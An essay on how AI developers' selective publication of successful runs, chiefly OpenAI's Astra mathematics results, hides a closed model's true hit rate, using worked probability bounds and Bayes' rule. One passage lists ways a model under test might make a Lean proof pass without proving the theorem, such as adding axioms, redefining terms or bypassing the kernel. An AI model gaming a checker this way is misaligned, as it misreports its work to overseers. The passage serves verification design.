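# Selective disclosure and the hidden hit rate of closed scientific models

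## Closed scientific models and the meanings of "hit rate"

Selective disclosure in science means publishing some results and withholding others. Developers of AI models that do research can do this on a large scale by running a model thousands of times in private and publishing only the successful runs. Outsiders can check each published result, but they cannot see the denominator, the total number of attempts or problems from which the published successes came, so they cannot tell how often the model succeeds.

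A clear case is OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026. It presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, which nobody outside the company could use at the time. One result tightened the limit on how densely spheres can pack in spaces of many dimensions. Another settled a long-standing question by showing that non-sofic groups, a kind of algebraic object, exist. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript, machine-checkable proofs of all ten results and model-generated accounts of its reasoning. But the company called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried.

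Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed the omission the same day in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. He thought the release was decently transparent, but he wanted to see the prompts and noted that there was no information on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, partly answered this in a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*: "yes we did try other major problems without success". Brown added that the company had not spent much on each problem and could use much more computing power. The hit rate's denominator, the number of problems tried, is therefore larger than ten, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

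Brown also said that the successes included no Millennium Prize problem "(yet)". These are seven famous problems that each carry a large cash prize. Willison recorded that on 1 September OpenAI set a later internal model to work on all the Millennium problems still open. About a month after Brown's remark, the company claimed a solution to one of them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That article covers a further release in October, for which OpenAI did give a rough count of the problems posed. A failure to solve a problem applies only to a particular model and budget, and a later attempt may soon succeed.

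The complaint that failures go unreported predates the August release. Terence Tao said in his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not," a line Adamczewski and Bloom quote in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Epoch AI, the research institute where Adamczewski works, adds that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

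The one cost figure that OpenAI gave, roughly $2,000, covers all ten results, an average of about $200 each. OpenAI described it as the price of the "total number of tokens" that went into solving "these problems", meaning the ten on its list. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.) Thezvi and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also took the figure to cover all ten, but Willison took it to be the price of each result.

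The figure is still narrow. OpenAI priced the tokens at the rates for Sol, another of its models, and the figure covers finding the arguments but not the later work of writing them up and formalizing them. It also covers only the problems that ended in a solution, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* likewise reads it as the price of the successful solutions. It excludes spending on Brown's other major problems, and the wording leaves unclear whether it includes failed runs on the ten solved problems. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Senén Barro, that the price of a winning lottery ticket does not show what the player spent unless you also know how many tickets the player bought.

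### Why developers keep a model closed

A closed model is one that outsiders can neither download nor query, so they see only what the developer publishes. People often use the word more loosely, for any model whose developer sells access but keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces) private. GPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, is closed only in the looser sense, because anyone with an account can measure its hit rate by asking it a hundred questions and counting the wrong answers.

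Many models are closed only temporarily. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, were later able to run GPT-6 Astra themselves. This access is of limited help, because OpenAI credited the August results to "an internal version", and outsiders cannot tell how closely that version resembles the model they can now query.

The simplest reason to keep a model closed is that the developer hasn't finished it. OpenAI tries its models on open research problems during development, so a model can produce theorems months before it becomes a product. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company says it is working towards a responsible release of the model behind the October manuscripts but has not named a date.

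Competition is another reason. A rival with access can measure a model's strengths and train on its answers. The rivalry also extends to authorship. According to Willison's account of the September result, OpenAI refused to have the mathematician Levent Alpöge as a co-author because he works for Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic has closed models too. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Alpöge used some of them in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

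Misuse is another concern, because a model that can find weaknesses in cryptography for its developer can also find them for a thief. Willison notes that a few days before the August release, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found such weaknesses in a search that cost $100,000 in tokens.

The first two reasons stop applying with time, but the danger of misuse may not, and it does not depend on the model behaving like an agent. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how probable an answer is, without pursuing goals of its own. That design addresses the danger of an AI system acting against people's wishes, but it offers less protection against a person who uses an excellent predictor to find out which change would make a virus spread faster. The owner of such a predictor might reasonably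 keep it closed permanently and publish selected predictions, and outsiders would have to judge it by those alone.

### Sound checks and fallible checks

Whatever the reason a model is closed, outsiders can still see its published results. How much they can learn from a result depends on how well they can check it.

OpenAI's ten proofs came with certificates in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean proof states the theorem in code, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and then gives the argument. A small program called the kernel accepts the argument only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone who cannot fill in a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will still compile the file, but with a warning. A finished proof has no such placeholders, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's repository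 has none.

A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem named in its title. Adamczewski and Bloom list ways this can happen, because a model under test might find any of them. A submission can assume the result as an extra axiom, prove a theorem that merely resembles the right one, redefine a term in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial, or bypass the kernel. To guard against these failures, they use Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. It requires the submitted statement to be identical to a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

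No tool can confirm that the trusted copy expresses the question mathematicians had in mind, so a person has to read it. Bloom did this for the machine-written statements in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

A check is sound if it practically never passes a false result. Lean meets this standard as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the claimed result, which is much easier to check than the proof. A specialist who distrusts OpenAI can read ten formal statements and their underlying definitions, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the 249 pages of argument.

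Lean checks only correctness. Within days of the August release, mathematicians found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, as Scientific American reported. One of the mathematicians, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, called it research misconduct. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of the earlier papers on the group theory problem, responded more warmly and described Astra's step as both creative and elementary. OpenAI had originally written that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but it removed that sentence. The mistake was in the announcement and did not affect the theorems. Anything a developer writes about how many attempts it made, or how cheaply, is also part of the announcement, and no certificate can verify it.

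A fallible check sometimes passes false results. In mathematics that check is usually refereeing. One example is First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research problems they have solved but not published. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round, and it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, it considered at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct. One answer it had been confident in turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers of the second round recruited thirty referees to read 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each submission. That is more care than most journal articles get, but the verdicts still depend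 on the referees' judgment.

Computational checks can also be unreliable. HorizonMath, another collection of open problems, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision, but recommends treating such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. A second collection dropped two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs were not reliable enough.

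Nearly every check in experimental science is fallible. A laboratory that tests whether a compound blocks an enzyme will occasionally record a false hit because the compound interferes with the measurement or a sample was contaminated. Repeating the test with a different method catches many of these errors, but it takes extra work and misses some.

### Three rates from the same runs

"Hit rate" can refer to several fractions, and their values can differ widely. All of them are based on attempts, where an attempt is one run of the model on one problem under a stated budget of computing or money. The budget is part of the definition because it can affect the result. Brown remarked that OpenAI had spent little on each problem, so a problem on the failure list in August might have moved to the success list if OpenAI had spent ten times as much.

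The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that give a correct result. The success rate per problem is the share of problems the model solves at least once within the budget for each problem. The accuracy of claims is the share of correct results among those the model presents as correct, so it leaves out every attempt that ends without an answer.

Suppose a developer has a model attempt each of 100 problems 20 times, for 2,000 attempts in all. On 10 of the problems, 10 of the 20 attempts succeed. On another 20 problems, 5 of the 20 attempts succeed. On the remaining 70, every attempt fails. That gives 100 + 100 = 200 correct proofs. The model presents all 200 as correct, along with 50 proofs that contain a mistake. The other 1,750 attempts end without a finished proof.

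| Rate | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 200 of 2,000 attempts | 10% |
| Success rate per problem, at 20 attempts each | 30 of 100 problems | 30% |
| Accuracy of claims | 200 of 250 claimed proofs | 80% |

A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures as the hit rate. The 10% matters to someone who plans to ask the model a question only once. The 30% matters more to a laboratory that can afford repeated attempts and has a good way of checking them, and the 80% matters to a reader with a single unchecked proof.

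For a single problem, simple arithmetic connects the first two rates. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 1% and n = 300, this comes to about 95%, so a model that fails 99 times in 100 on a problem will very likely solve it at least once if the developer runs it 300 times.

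Someone then has to find the solution among the failures. Best-of-n selection means drawing n samples for one problem and showing only the best, and the formula describes its success only if someone can recognise the correct sample. Lean makes that easy. If the only check is a reader's impression, the best-looking of 300 proofs may be persuasive but wrong.

The formula also breaks down when people apply it to a whole set of problems with a single average q. In the example the average is 10%, and 1 − 0.9^20 is about 88%, which would mean 88 solved problems. The model solved 30. Most of its successes fell on problems it had already solved, where an extra success adds nothing, and on 70 problems no number of attempts helped. The gap widens with the number of attempts, if one takes the chances per attempt to be 50%, 25% and zero for the three groups of problems:

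| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, by the formula with q = 10% | Problems solved on average, with the three groups kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 41 | 25 |
| 20 | 88 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 |

Averaging the chances before applying the formula gives too high an answer whenever problems differ in difficulty and each gets more than one attempt, because 1 − (1 − q)^n climbs steeply at first and then flattens as q rises. Running the formula backwards also gives a wrong answer. Someone who knew only that the model had solved 30% of the problems at 20 attempts each would calculate a success rate per attempt of about 1.8%, when the true rate is 10%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which can be false, for instance when a later attempt starts from the notes of an earlier one. An outsider would need the results for each problem to convert one rate into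 the other.

### A fully reported rate: the sum-product trials

A paper from July 2026 reports failures as well as successes on a problem about sums and products. Given a finite set of N numbers, the set of all sums of two members and the set of all products of two members can each have up to roughly N²/2 members. Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that at least one of these two sets always has close to the maximum size, at least N^(2 − o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as N grows. In 2026 Bloom and three colleagues disproved this for the real numbers by constructing arbitrarily large sets for which both sizes are at most N^(2 − c), where c is a fixed positive number.

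Yichen Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, asked whether a model already on sale to the public could have found a disproof by itself. GPT-5.5 Pro came out before Bloom and his colleagues published, so their proof could not have been in its training data, and Huang switched off web search and all other tools. Each trial used three prompts, which told the model to develop a plan, write a complete proof, and then check the proof for gaps and repair them. Seven of the eight independent trials produced correct proofs. In the eighth, the model's first plan went in the wrong direction and it never recovered, but its final answer identified the remaining gap.

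These eight runs yield all three rates. The success rate per attempt is 7 of 8, or 87.5%. The success rate per problem is 1 of 1, which is accurate but almost uninformative. The accuracy of claims is 7 of 7, since the model did not present its argument in the failed run as finished.

Huang also counted the tokens used in both successful and failed trials, whereas it is unclear whether OpenAI's $2,000 figure includes failed attempts. The seven successful trials used 125,300 reasoning tokens on average. The failed trial used 182,200, more than any of the others. Including the failure, each correct proof took 151,300 tokens, about a fifth more than the average for the successful trials. The difference is small because the model nearly always succeeded. If it succeeded once in a hundred attempts of similar length, each proof would take about a hundred times as many tokens as the successful run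 alone.

A standard 95% confidence interval for 7 successes in 8 trials runs from about 47% to over 99%. The experiment therefore rules out a model that rarely succeeds on this problem, but eight trials are too few to estimate the rate much more precisely. The check was also fallible, because Huang verified the proofs himself, with help from GPT-5.5 models in understanding them, and did not use Lean. But he released the code, intermediate outputs and proofs, so anyone willing to pay for the tokens can run more trials while the model remains on sale.

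The 87.5% is a rate for one problem under favourable conditions. Huang's prompt told the model that the theorem was true and that mathematicians had accepted a proof, so the model did not have to work out whether to prove the conjecture or refute it. He suggests that an experimenter who did not know the answer could run both versions, at about twice the cost. The choice of problem matters more, because Huang picked one that people had just solved, so a proof within reach certainly existed. Alpöge had the same advantage when he tried Anthropic's Claude Fable on Astra's ten problems and, by thezvi's account, solved five within a day. Success is rarer on problems that nobody has solved, as thezvi concedes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 that Bloom selected for *FrontierMath Erdős*.

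Alpöge had already announced a proof of the sum-product result, produced by an agent built on Claude Mythos. Huang could compare that proof's construction with his own seven, but he could not compare success rates, because the agent is closed and neither its chance of success per run nor the cost of a run is public.

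## Why correct published results do not reveal the hit rate

Huang knew how all eight of his runs ended. An outsider looking at a closed model usually has only a list of successes, which doesn't show how often the model fails. Even if everything the developer wrote is honest, ten true published theorems could come from a model that is usually right or from one that is nearly always wrong.

The argument assumes that the developer can tell which of the model's outputs are correct, publishes only those, and does not reveal how many attempts it made. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean makes the first assumption nearly true. The second does not require bad faith, since a run that ends without a proof leaves little worth publishing.

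If all three hold, every published result is correct whatever the model's success rate is. A model that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds once in a thousand both have error-free records, because the developer doesn't publish the failures. The absence of errors reflects the quality of the internal filter. The number of published results is also a poor guide to the success rate, because it depends on how many attempts the developer made and how many of the correct results it chose to publish.

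OpenAI's August release fits these premises closely. The October release fits them less well, because OpenAI gave a rough count of the problems it had posed and did not formalize every manuscript. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the collection has since shrunk from 722 manuscripts to 719, and that the three withdrawn ones came from the group without Lean proofs. So the internal filter was imperfect, but the withdrawals don't show how many problems the model failed to solve.

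In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of his lecture, Terence Tao (2026) complains that developers announce successes and not failures. He sets out the disputed claim about AI as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some non-trivial success rate. Each "some" is a blank, and people who argue about AI and mathematics have often filled the blanks differently. A published proof fills in the tool, the field and the task, but not the success rate, and often not the expense or the supervision.

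Tao describes the reporting bias as severe and says developers often do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help or the overlap with earlier literature. He does not estimate the size of the bias, and he sets the question of capability aside for the rest of the lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom, who build on his list, use the phrase "a numerator without a denominator" for successes reported without the number of attempts.

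### Fifteen attempts or twenty thousand

Suppose a developer publishes ten correct results and describes them as a selection, which implies that its model produced at least ten. If the model made 15 attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, the probability of at least ten successes is 0.998. If it made 20,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance, the probability is 0.995. The published record is almost equally likely in both cases, even though the hit rates differ by a factor of 900.

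| Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Probability of at least ten correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 0.998 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.996 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.995 |

The table could have more rows, up to the number of attempts the developer can pay for. The published results are consistent with any hit rate above zero, though in OpenAI's case Noam Brown's remark about unsolved problems rules out 100%.

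Ten correct results would not reveal the hit rate even if the developer published every correct result. A developer making 20,000 attempts at a 0.1% hit rate would expect about 20 successes, but the probability of exactly ten is still about 0.6%, compared with about 1.0% for 15 attempts at 90%. Neither fits especially well, but the two probabilities differ by less than a factor of two, and 10,000 attempts at 0.1% would fit better than either, at about 12.5%.

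An outsider with no idea of the number of attempts n might think that 10 to 20 attempts are about as plausible as 10,000 to 20,000. That amounts to giving each n a weight proportional to 1/n. If the outsider's guess about n also does not depend on the success rate q, the weighted probability of exactly ten successes is

Σ (1/n) · C(n, 10) · q^10 · (1 − q)^(n − 10) = 1/10,

where the sum runs over every n from 10 upwards and C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose which ten attempts succeed. The answer is 1/10 for every q above zero. To see why, replace C(n, 10)/n by C(n − 1, 9)/10. What remains, apart from the factor of 1/10, is the probability that the tenth success arrives on exactly the nth attempt, and those probabilities add up to 1. The ten results therefore leave this outsider's opinion of the rate exactly where it was. Other weights would favour some rates over others, but the preference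 would come from the outsider's guess about n.

Collecting more successes does not reveal the hit rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed nearly 33,000 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. It found 717 records of named open problems in papers that disclosed substantial help from AI, and 510 of these, or 71%, were labelled fully resolved. A mathematician whose model gets nowhere will often write no paper, and that attempt is missing from the 717 records, so 71% is not a success rate. A language model assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics independently. The paper therefore treats the figure as evidence about the claims people make.

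Rates were much lower in two tests that fixed the list of problems beforehand. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave three models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with at most $50 to spend on each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147, or 30%. On the much harder Erdős problems that Bloom chose, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3%. Unlike the 71%, these two rates include failures in the denominator. The three percentages come from different problems and models, however, so the differences between them do not measure reporting bias.

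### One sample or the best of a thousand

Samples can also go missing within each problem. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves half of all the problems it tries, but not how many samples it drew for each. If every problem is equally hard and the samples are independent, the best-of-n formula gives 1 − (1 − q)^n = 1/2, and so

q = 1 − 2^(−1/n).

| Samples per problem | Success rate per sample, if half of the problems get solved |
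|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

If the problems differ in difficulty, readers cannot calculate the hit rate even if they know the number of samples. If a developer draws 1,000 samples per problem and reports that the model solved half of the problems, the model might have solved each of those problems just once, in which case only 0.05% of all samples were correct. It might also have solved them every time, in which case 50% were correct.

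Adamczewski and Bloom provide a real example. After finishing their benchmark, they ran GPT-6 Astra on its problems repeatedly, with varying budgets. The model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It disproved a conjecture about almost bipartite graphs in all six attempts, but proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size, in only one of three. A reader who saw only the five Lean proofs could not tell how reliably the model had resolved each conjecture.

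The same reader would see a perfect published record, because all five proofs are correct, but would not know about the 56 unsolved conjectures on which Astra failed in all 172 of its completed attempts. Including the 20 attempts on the five solved conjectures, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, n is close to 1 and the most favorable row of the table applies. But Lean cannot confirm the claim, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating it as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results.

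Even independent tests can combine several attempts into one figure. Tao praises the second round of First Proof as an assessment under controlled conditions. In that round, seven of ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems. That total alone is consistent with the best single system having solved as few as two problems or as many as seven. First Proof's organisers could work out the separate scores because they had the referees' grades for each system.

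### What a known denominator adds

Suppose the developer now reveals that the model produced 1,000 outputs, but publishes only 50, all correct, and keeps the rest private. An outsider can use a method associated with the economist Charles Manski, who developed worst-case bounds for data with missing answers. The outsider calculates the hit rate first as if every unpublished output were wrong, then as if every one were correct. The true hit rate must lie between the two results.

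Write w for the share of the withheld outputs that are correct. The share of all outputs that are correct is then

50/1,000 + (950/1,000) · w.

Nothing the developer has published restricts w, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The hit rate is 5% if every withheld output is wrong and 100% if every one is right. Until someone examines the withheld outputs, or at least a random sample of them, there is no reason to favor one value in that range over another.

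The range is 95 percentage points wide because the developer withheld 95% of the outputs. Publishing more correct results would raise the floor but leave the ceiling at 100%. With 400 published and correct, for example, the range would be 40% to 100%. Publishing failures would lower the ceiling. If the developer published its original 50 successes along with 200 failures, the range would be 5% to 80%.

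The same calculation applies to OpenAI's October release. The Free Press Journal reports roughly 4,000 problems posed and 722 manuscripts produced, grouped into 372 families. A family can hold a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so manuscripts do not match problems one to one. If each family correctly answers a different posed problem, the model solved at least 372 of 4,000, or about 9%. If each manuscript does, the model solved at least 18% or so. Errors in the unformalized manuscripts would lower either figure.

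OpenAI's release barely limits how high the model's hit rate could be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may also have solved many lesser problems whose solutions OpenAI withheld. The release is consistent with a hit rate of either 9% or 60% per problem.

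A floor of 9% is still more than outsiders had before. In September OpenAI had announced that the model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems", but it didn't name them or publish proofs, so outsiders could not derive a floor. The August release gave ten proofs but not how many problems OpenAI had tried, which makes it hard to measure progress by comparing releases. The increase from ten results to 372 families within about two months does not show that the hit rate rose. If OpenAI had tried 20 problems in August, for example, the earlier model would have solved half of them, well above the October floor. The two counts alone do not establish that the later model is stronger, though there are other reasons to think so, such as the difficulty of the problems it solved.

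### Forecasts that came true

Some scientific models produce probabilities rather than proofs, such as a 60% chance that a compound will bind to a protein. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would answer this way. The natural test of such a model is whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the outcomes it gives a 60% chance actually happen. A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong about individual cases, so testing calibration requires the misses as well as the hits.

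Suppose the model makes 1,000 forecasts at 60% and 600 come true, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Once the outcomes are known, the developer publishes only 50 of the forecasts that came true. An outsider sees 50 events that the model called 60% likely, all of which happened. Taken at face value, this record would make the model look much too cautious.

The developer could have published the same 50 hits whether all 1,000 forecasts came true or only those 50 did. If all of them came true, the model was too cautious. If only those 50 did, events that the model called 60% likely happened 5% of the time. The hit rate could again be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and the published record gives no reason to prefer 60%, the rate at which the model would be perfectly calibrated.

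Applying a scoring rule to the published forecasts does not reveal the hit rate either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Each published hit scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Over all 1,000 forecasts, the calibrated model scores 0.24 and the model with only 50 hits scores 0.35, but the published forecasts average 0.16 for both models.

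A developer that wanted to look well calibrated could publish selected misses along with hits. From the same 1,000 forecasts, it could publish 30 that came true and 20 that did not. Its published 60% forecasts would then have come true exactly 60% of the time. Even the model with only 50 hits has enough hits and misses to do this. A record that includes some failures is therefore not necessarily a fair sample.

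All this depends on the developer choosing which results to publish after it knows the outcomes. A developer that publishes its forecasts beforehand cannot select only the correct ones, though it can still choose which questions to publish forecasts for. Readers can then test the model's calibration on those questions, but its calibration on the unpublished ones may differ.

### What the successes do prove

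Defenders of published results can reply that the hit rate is the wrong measure. Before 2026, people disagreed about whether AI could do significant mathematical research at all, and a single correct proof can answer that question. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. The conjecture is a famous one about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart.

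The reply is right about what it covers. If the statement and the proof are correct, the theorem holds however many attempts it took. Published successes also set a minimum for the number of problems solved. After the August release, an outsider could say that OpenAI's model had solved at least ten serious problems, and no later disclosure about failures could reduce that number.

A minimum count can sometimes give a minimum rate. Thezvi cites an estimate by Proof of Atlas that the October release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. If the proofs hold up, the model has solved at least 18% of that list, whether or not it tried the rest. Its success rate on the problems it tried could then be anywhere from 18%, if OpenAI posed all 500, to 100%, if OpenAI posed only those 90.

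An existence proof also establishes only that some combination of a model, a budget and human help reached the result once. Someone deciding whether to give the model a new problem needs to know the chance of success and the likely cost. This is why Epoch AI still built a collection of open problems to track the capability after granting that it exists.

### A ceiling on computing

A better reply is that no developer can make infinitely many attempts. A chimpanzee typing at random would eventually produce a proof of any provable theorem, but not in any practical amount of time. If outsiders know roughly how much computing a developer could have used, they can estimate the maximum number of attempts. Dividing the number of correct published results by that maximum gives an estimated minimum success rate.

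Let T be the most that the developer could have spent in total and c the least that one attempt could cost. The number of attempts n is then at most T/c. If k published results are correct and come from separate attempts, the share of attempts that succeeded is at least k/n, and therefore

share of successful attempts ≥ k · c / T.

OpenAI's ten August solutions cost about $200 each at the token prices it used. If every attempt, including failures, cost at least that much, the floor would depend on the total as follows.

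| Most the developer could have spent | Most attempts at $200 each | Lowest possible share of successes, given ten |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 500 | 2% |
| $1 million | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| $100 million | 500,000 | 0.002% |

The floor applies to the attempts the developer actually made. The underlying chance of success per attempt could be somewhat lower, because the developer may have been lucky. With ten successes, the usual 95% lower confidence limit is a little over half the observed share, or about 0.11% in the middle row. The floor rises in proportion to the number of successes, so a hundred results under the same ceiling would give a floor ten times as high.

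This argument is sound and rules out the most extreme brute-force explanations, but outsiders seldom know T or c. The cost of the successes can't stand in for T because it leaves out spending on failures. In the *OEIS Open* trial, the conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved cost $10 each on average, while its 345 failures typically reached the $50 limit. If all of them did, the total was about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

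The gap is wider on the Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra's 14 successful runs cost about $4,600 in total, while Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that all the attempts cost more than $220,000. A developer that reported only the cheapest successful run for each of the five solved conjectures could truthfully have given a total of about $1,600, less than a hundredth of the full cost. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten solutions may also count only selected successful runs.

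The minimum cost of an attempt is just as uncertain. In these experiments failures usually cost more than successes, because an agent that has not found a proof keeps going until its budget runs out. A developer trying to save money might instead stop unpromising runs after a few minutes, and could then afford many more attempts. The cost also depends on the prices used. Adamczewski and Bloom first calculated Astra's costs at Sol's rates, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, and later found that the real prices were about twice as high. A developer running its own model pays for chips and electricity, so the same sum probably buys it more attempts than a customer would get.

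The Erdős attempts also test the bound, since their true rate is known. If total spending was at most $220,000 and each attempt cost at least $47, the cost of the cheapest successful run, there were at most about 4,700 attempts, so 14 successes imply a rate of at least 0.3%. The observed rate was about 7%. The bound is therefore correct but low by a factor of more than 20, even though it uses a better figure for total spending than outsiders have for any closed model. It also puts no upper limit on the rate, because a developer with a large budget may have spent very little of it.

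### Modelling the selection

A statistician might try to estimate the hit rate by modelling how the developer chooses what to publish. In the example of 1,000 outputs with 50 published, suppose the developer publishes each correct output with probability p and never publishes a wrong one. On average it publishes 1,000 · s · p outputs, where s is the share of outputs that are correct. Setting this equal to 50 gives s = 5%/p.

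The share correct is 10% if p is one half and 50% if p is one tenth. This calculation gives a single number instead of the range given by the worst-case bounds, but the number depends on p. The 50 published results contain no information about p, because every combination of p and share correct with the same product predicts the same published count. To apply the model to the October release, an outsider would need to know how often OpenAI judged a correct result too minor to publish, which only OpenAI knows.

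More elaborate statistical models use more of the data. The best known is James Heckman's, from the 1970s, which has one equation for the quantity of interest and another for whether a case appears in the data. The standard version assumes that the unexplained parts of the two equations follow a joint normal distribution. It also works much better when some factor affects whether a case appears but not its outcome. For a closed model, that might be a conference deadline that leads the developer to publish whatever is ready. But an outsider with only the published proofs cannot fit the second equation, because that requires a list of the problems that the model failed to solve or whose solutions the developer withheld.

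The published proofs may include details such as the cost of each success, and an outsider could try to infer the hit rate from those with a statistical model. Suppose the cost of solving a problem, among those the AI model can solve, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $200, and the developer gives up on a problem after spending $300. If the AI model can solve every problem given enough spending, it solves 78% of them before the developer gives up. If it can solve only one problem in 20, however much is spent, it solves just under 4%. The costs of the successes follow the same distribution in both cases, so an outsider could not tell the two cases apart even from a complete and accurate list of those costs.

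Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. A selection model is still useful if its author states the assumptions and shows how the answer changes with them. In the last example, changing an assumption about problems that never appear in the record moves the answer from 78% to 4%. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had the same $300 limit, but they did not need such an assumption because they had the 66 failures as well as the two successes.

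## When the hidden rate affects belief in a published result

A hidden hit rate is a problem for a company deciding whether to buy access to the model, because the company needs to know how reliable the model is. It may not matter to a mathematician who wants to use one of the published theorems and only needs to know whether that theorem is true. People often confuse the reliability of the source with the truth of a particular result. For example, a sceptic may dismiss a machine-checked theorem because the model presumably failed on a thousand other problems, and an enthusiast may trust an unchecked manuscript because the developer's earlier ones held up.

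Whether the mathematician needs the hit rate depends on how often the available check passes a false result.

### From a passed check to a probability

Bayes' rule turns a passed check into a probability. Let π be the base rate, the share of correct results among the outputs that go into the check. Let t be the chance that the check passes a correct result, and f the chance that it passes a false one. A share πt of all outputs are correct and pass, and a share (1 − π)f are false and pass. The probability that a result is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

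πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 10,000 outputs go through a check with t = 95% and f = 5%. If half of the outputs are correct, 4,750 correct and 250 false results pass, so a result that passes has a 95% chance of being correct. If only 1% are correct, 95 of the 100 correct results and 495 of the 9,900 false ones pass. A result that passes then has only a 16% chance of being correct, since 95 of the 590 that pass are correct.

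The same rule is easier to use with odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a result is correct by t/f, which is 19 here. At a base rate of 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, they rise from 1 to 99 to only 19 to 99, so the result is still more likely false than true. For the probability to reach 95% from that base rate, the check could pass only about one in 2,000 false results.

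The table gives the probability that a result is correct after it passes three different checks, each of which passes 95% of correct results.

| Base rate | Check passes 5% of false results | Check passes 0.1% of false results | Check passes one false result in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% | 99.9% |

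The last column describes a sound check that misses one error in a million. That rate is illustrative, not a measured error rate for Lean. The sceptic's argument fails for a properly formalized theorem because, even if 999 of every 1,000 outputs were wrong, a result that passed this check would almost certainly be right. If a referee who misses one error in 20 checked the same model's outputs, nearly all the results that passed would be false.

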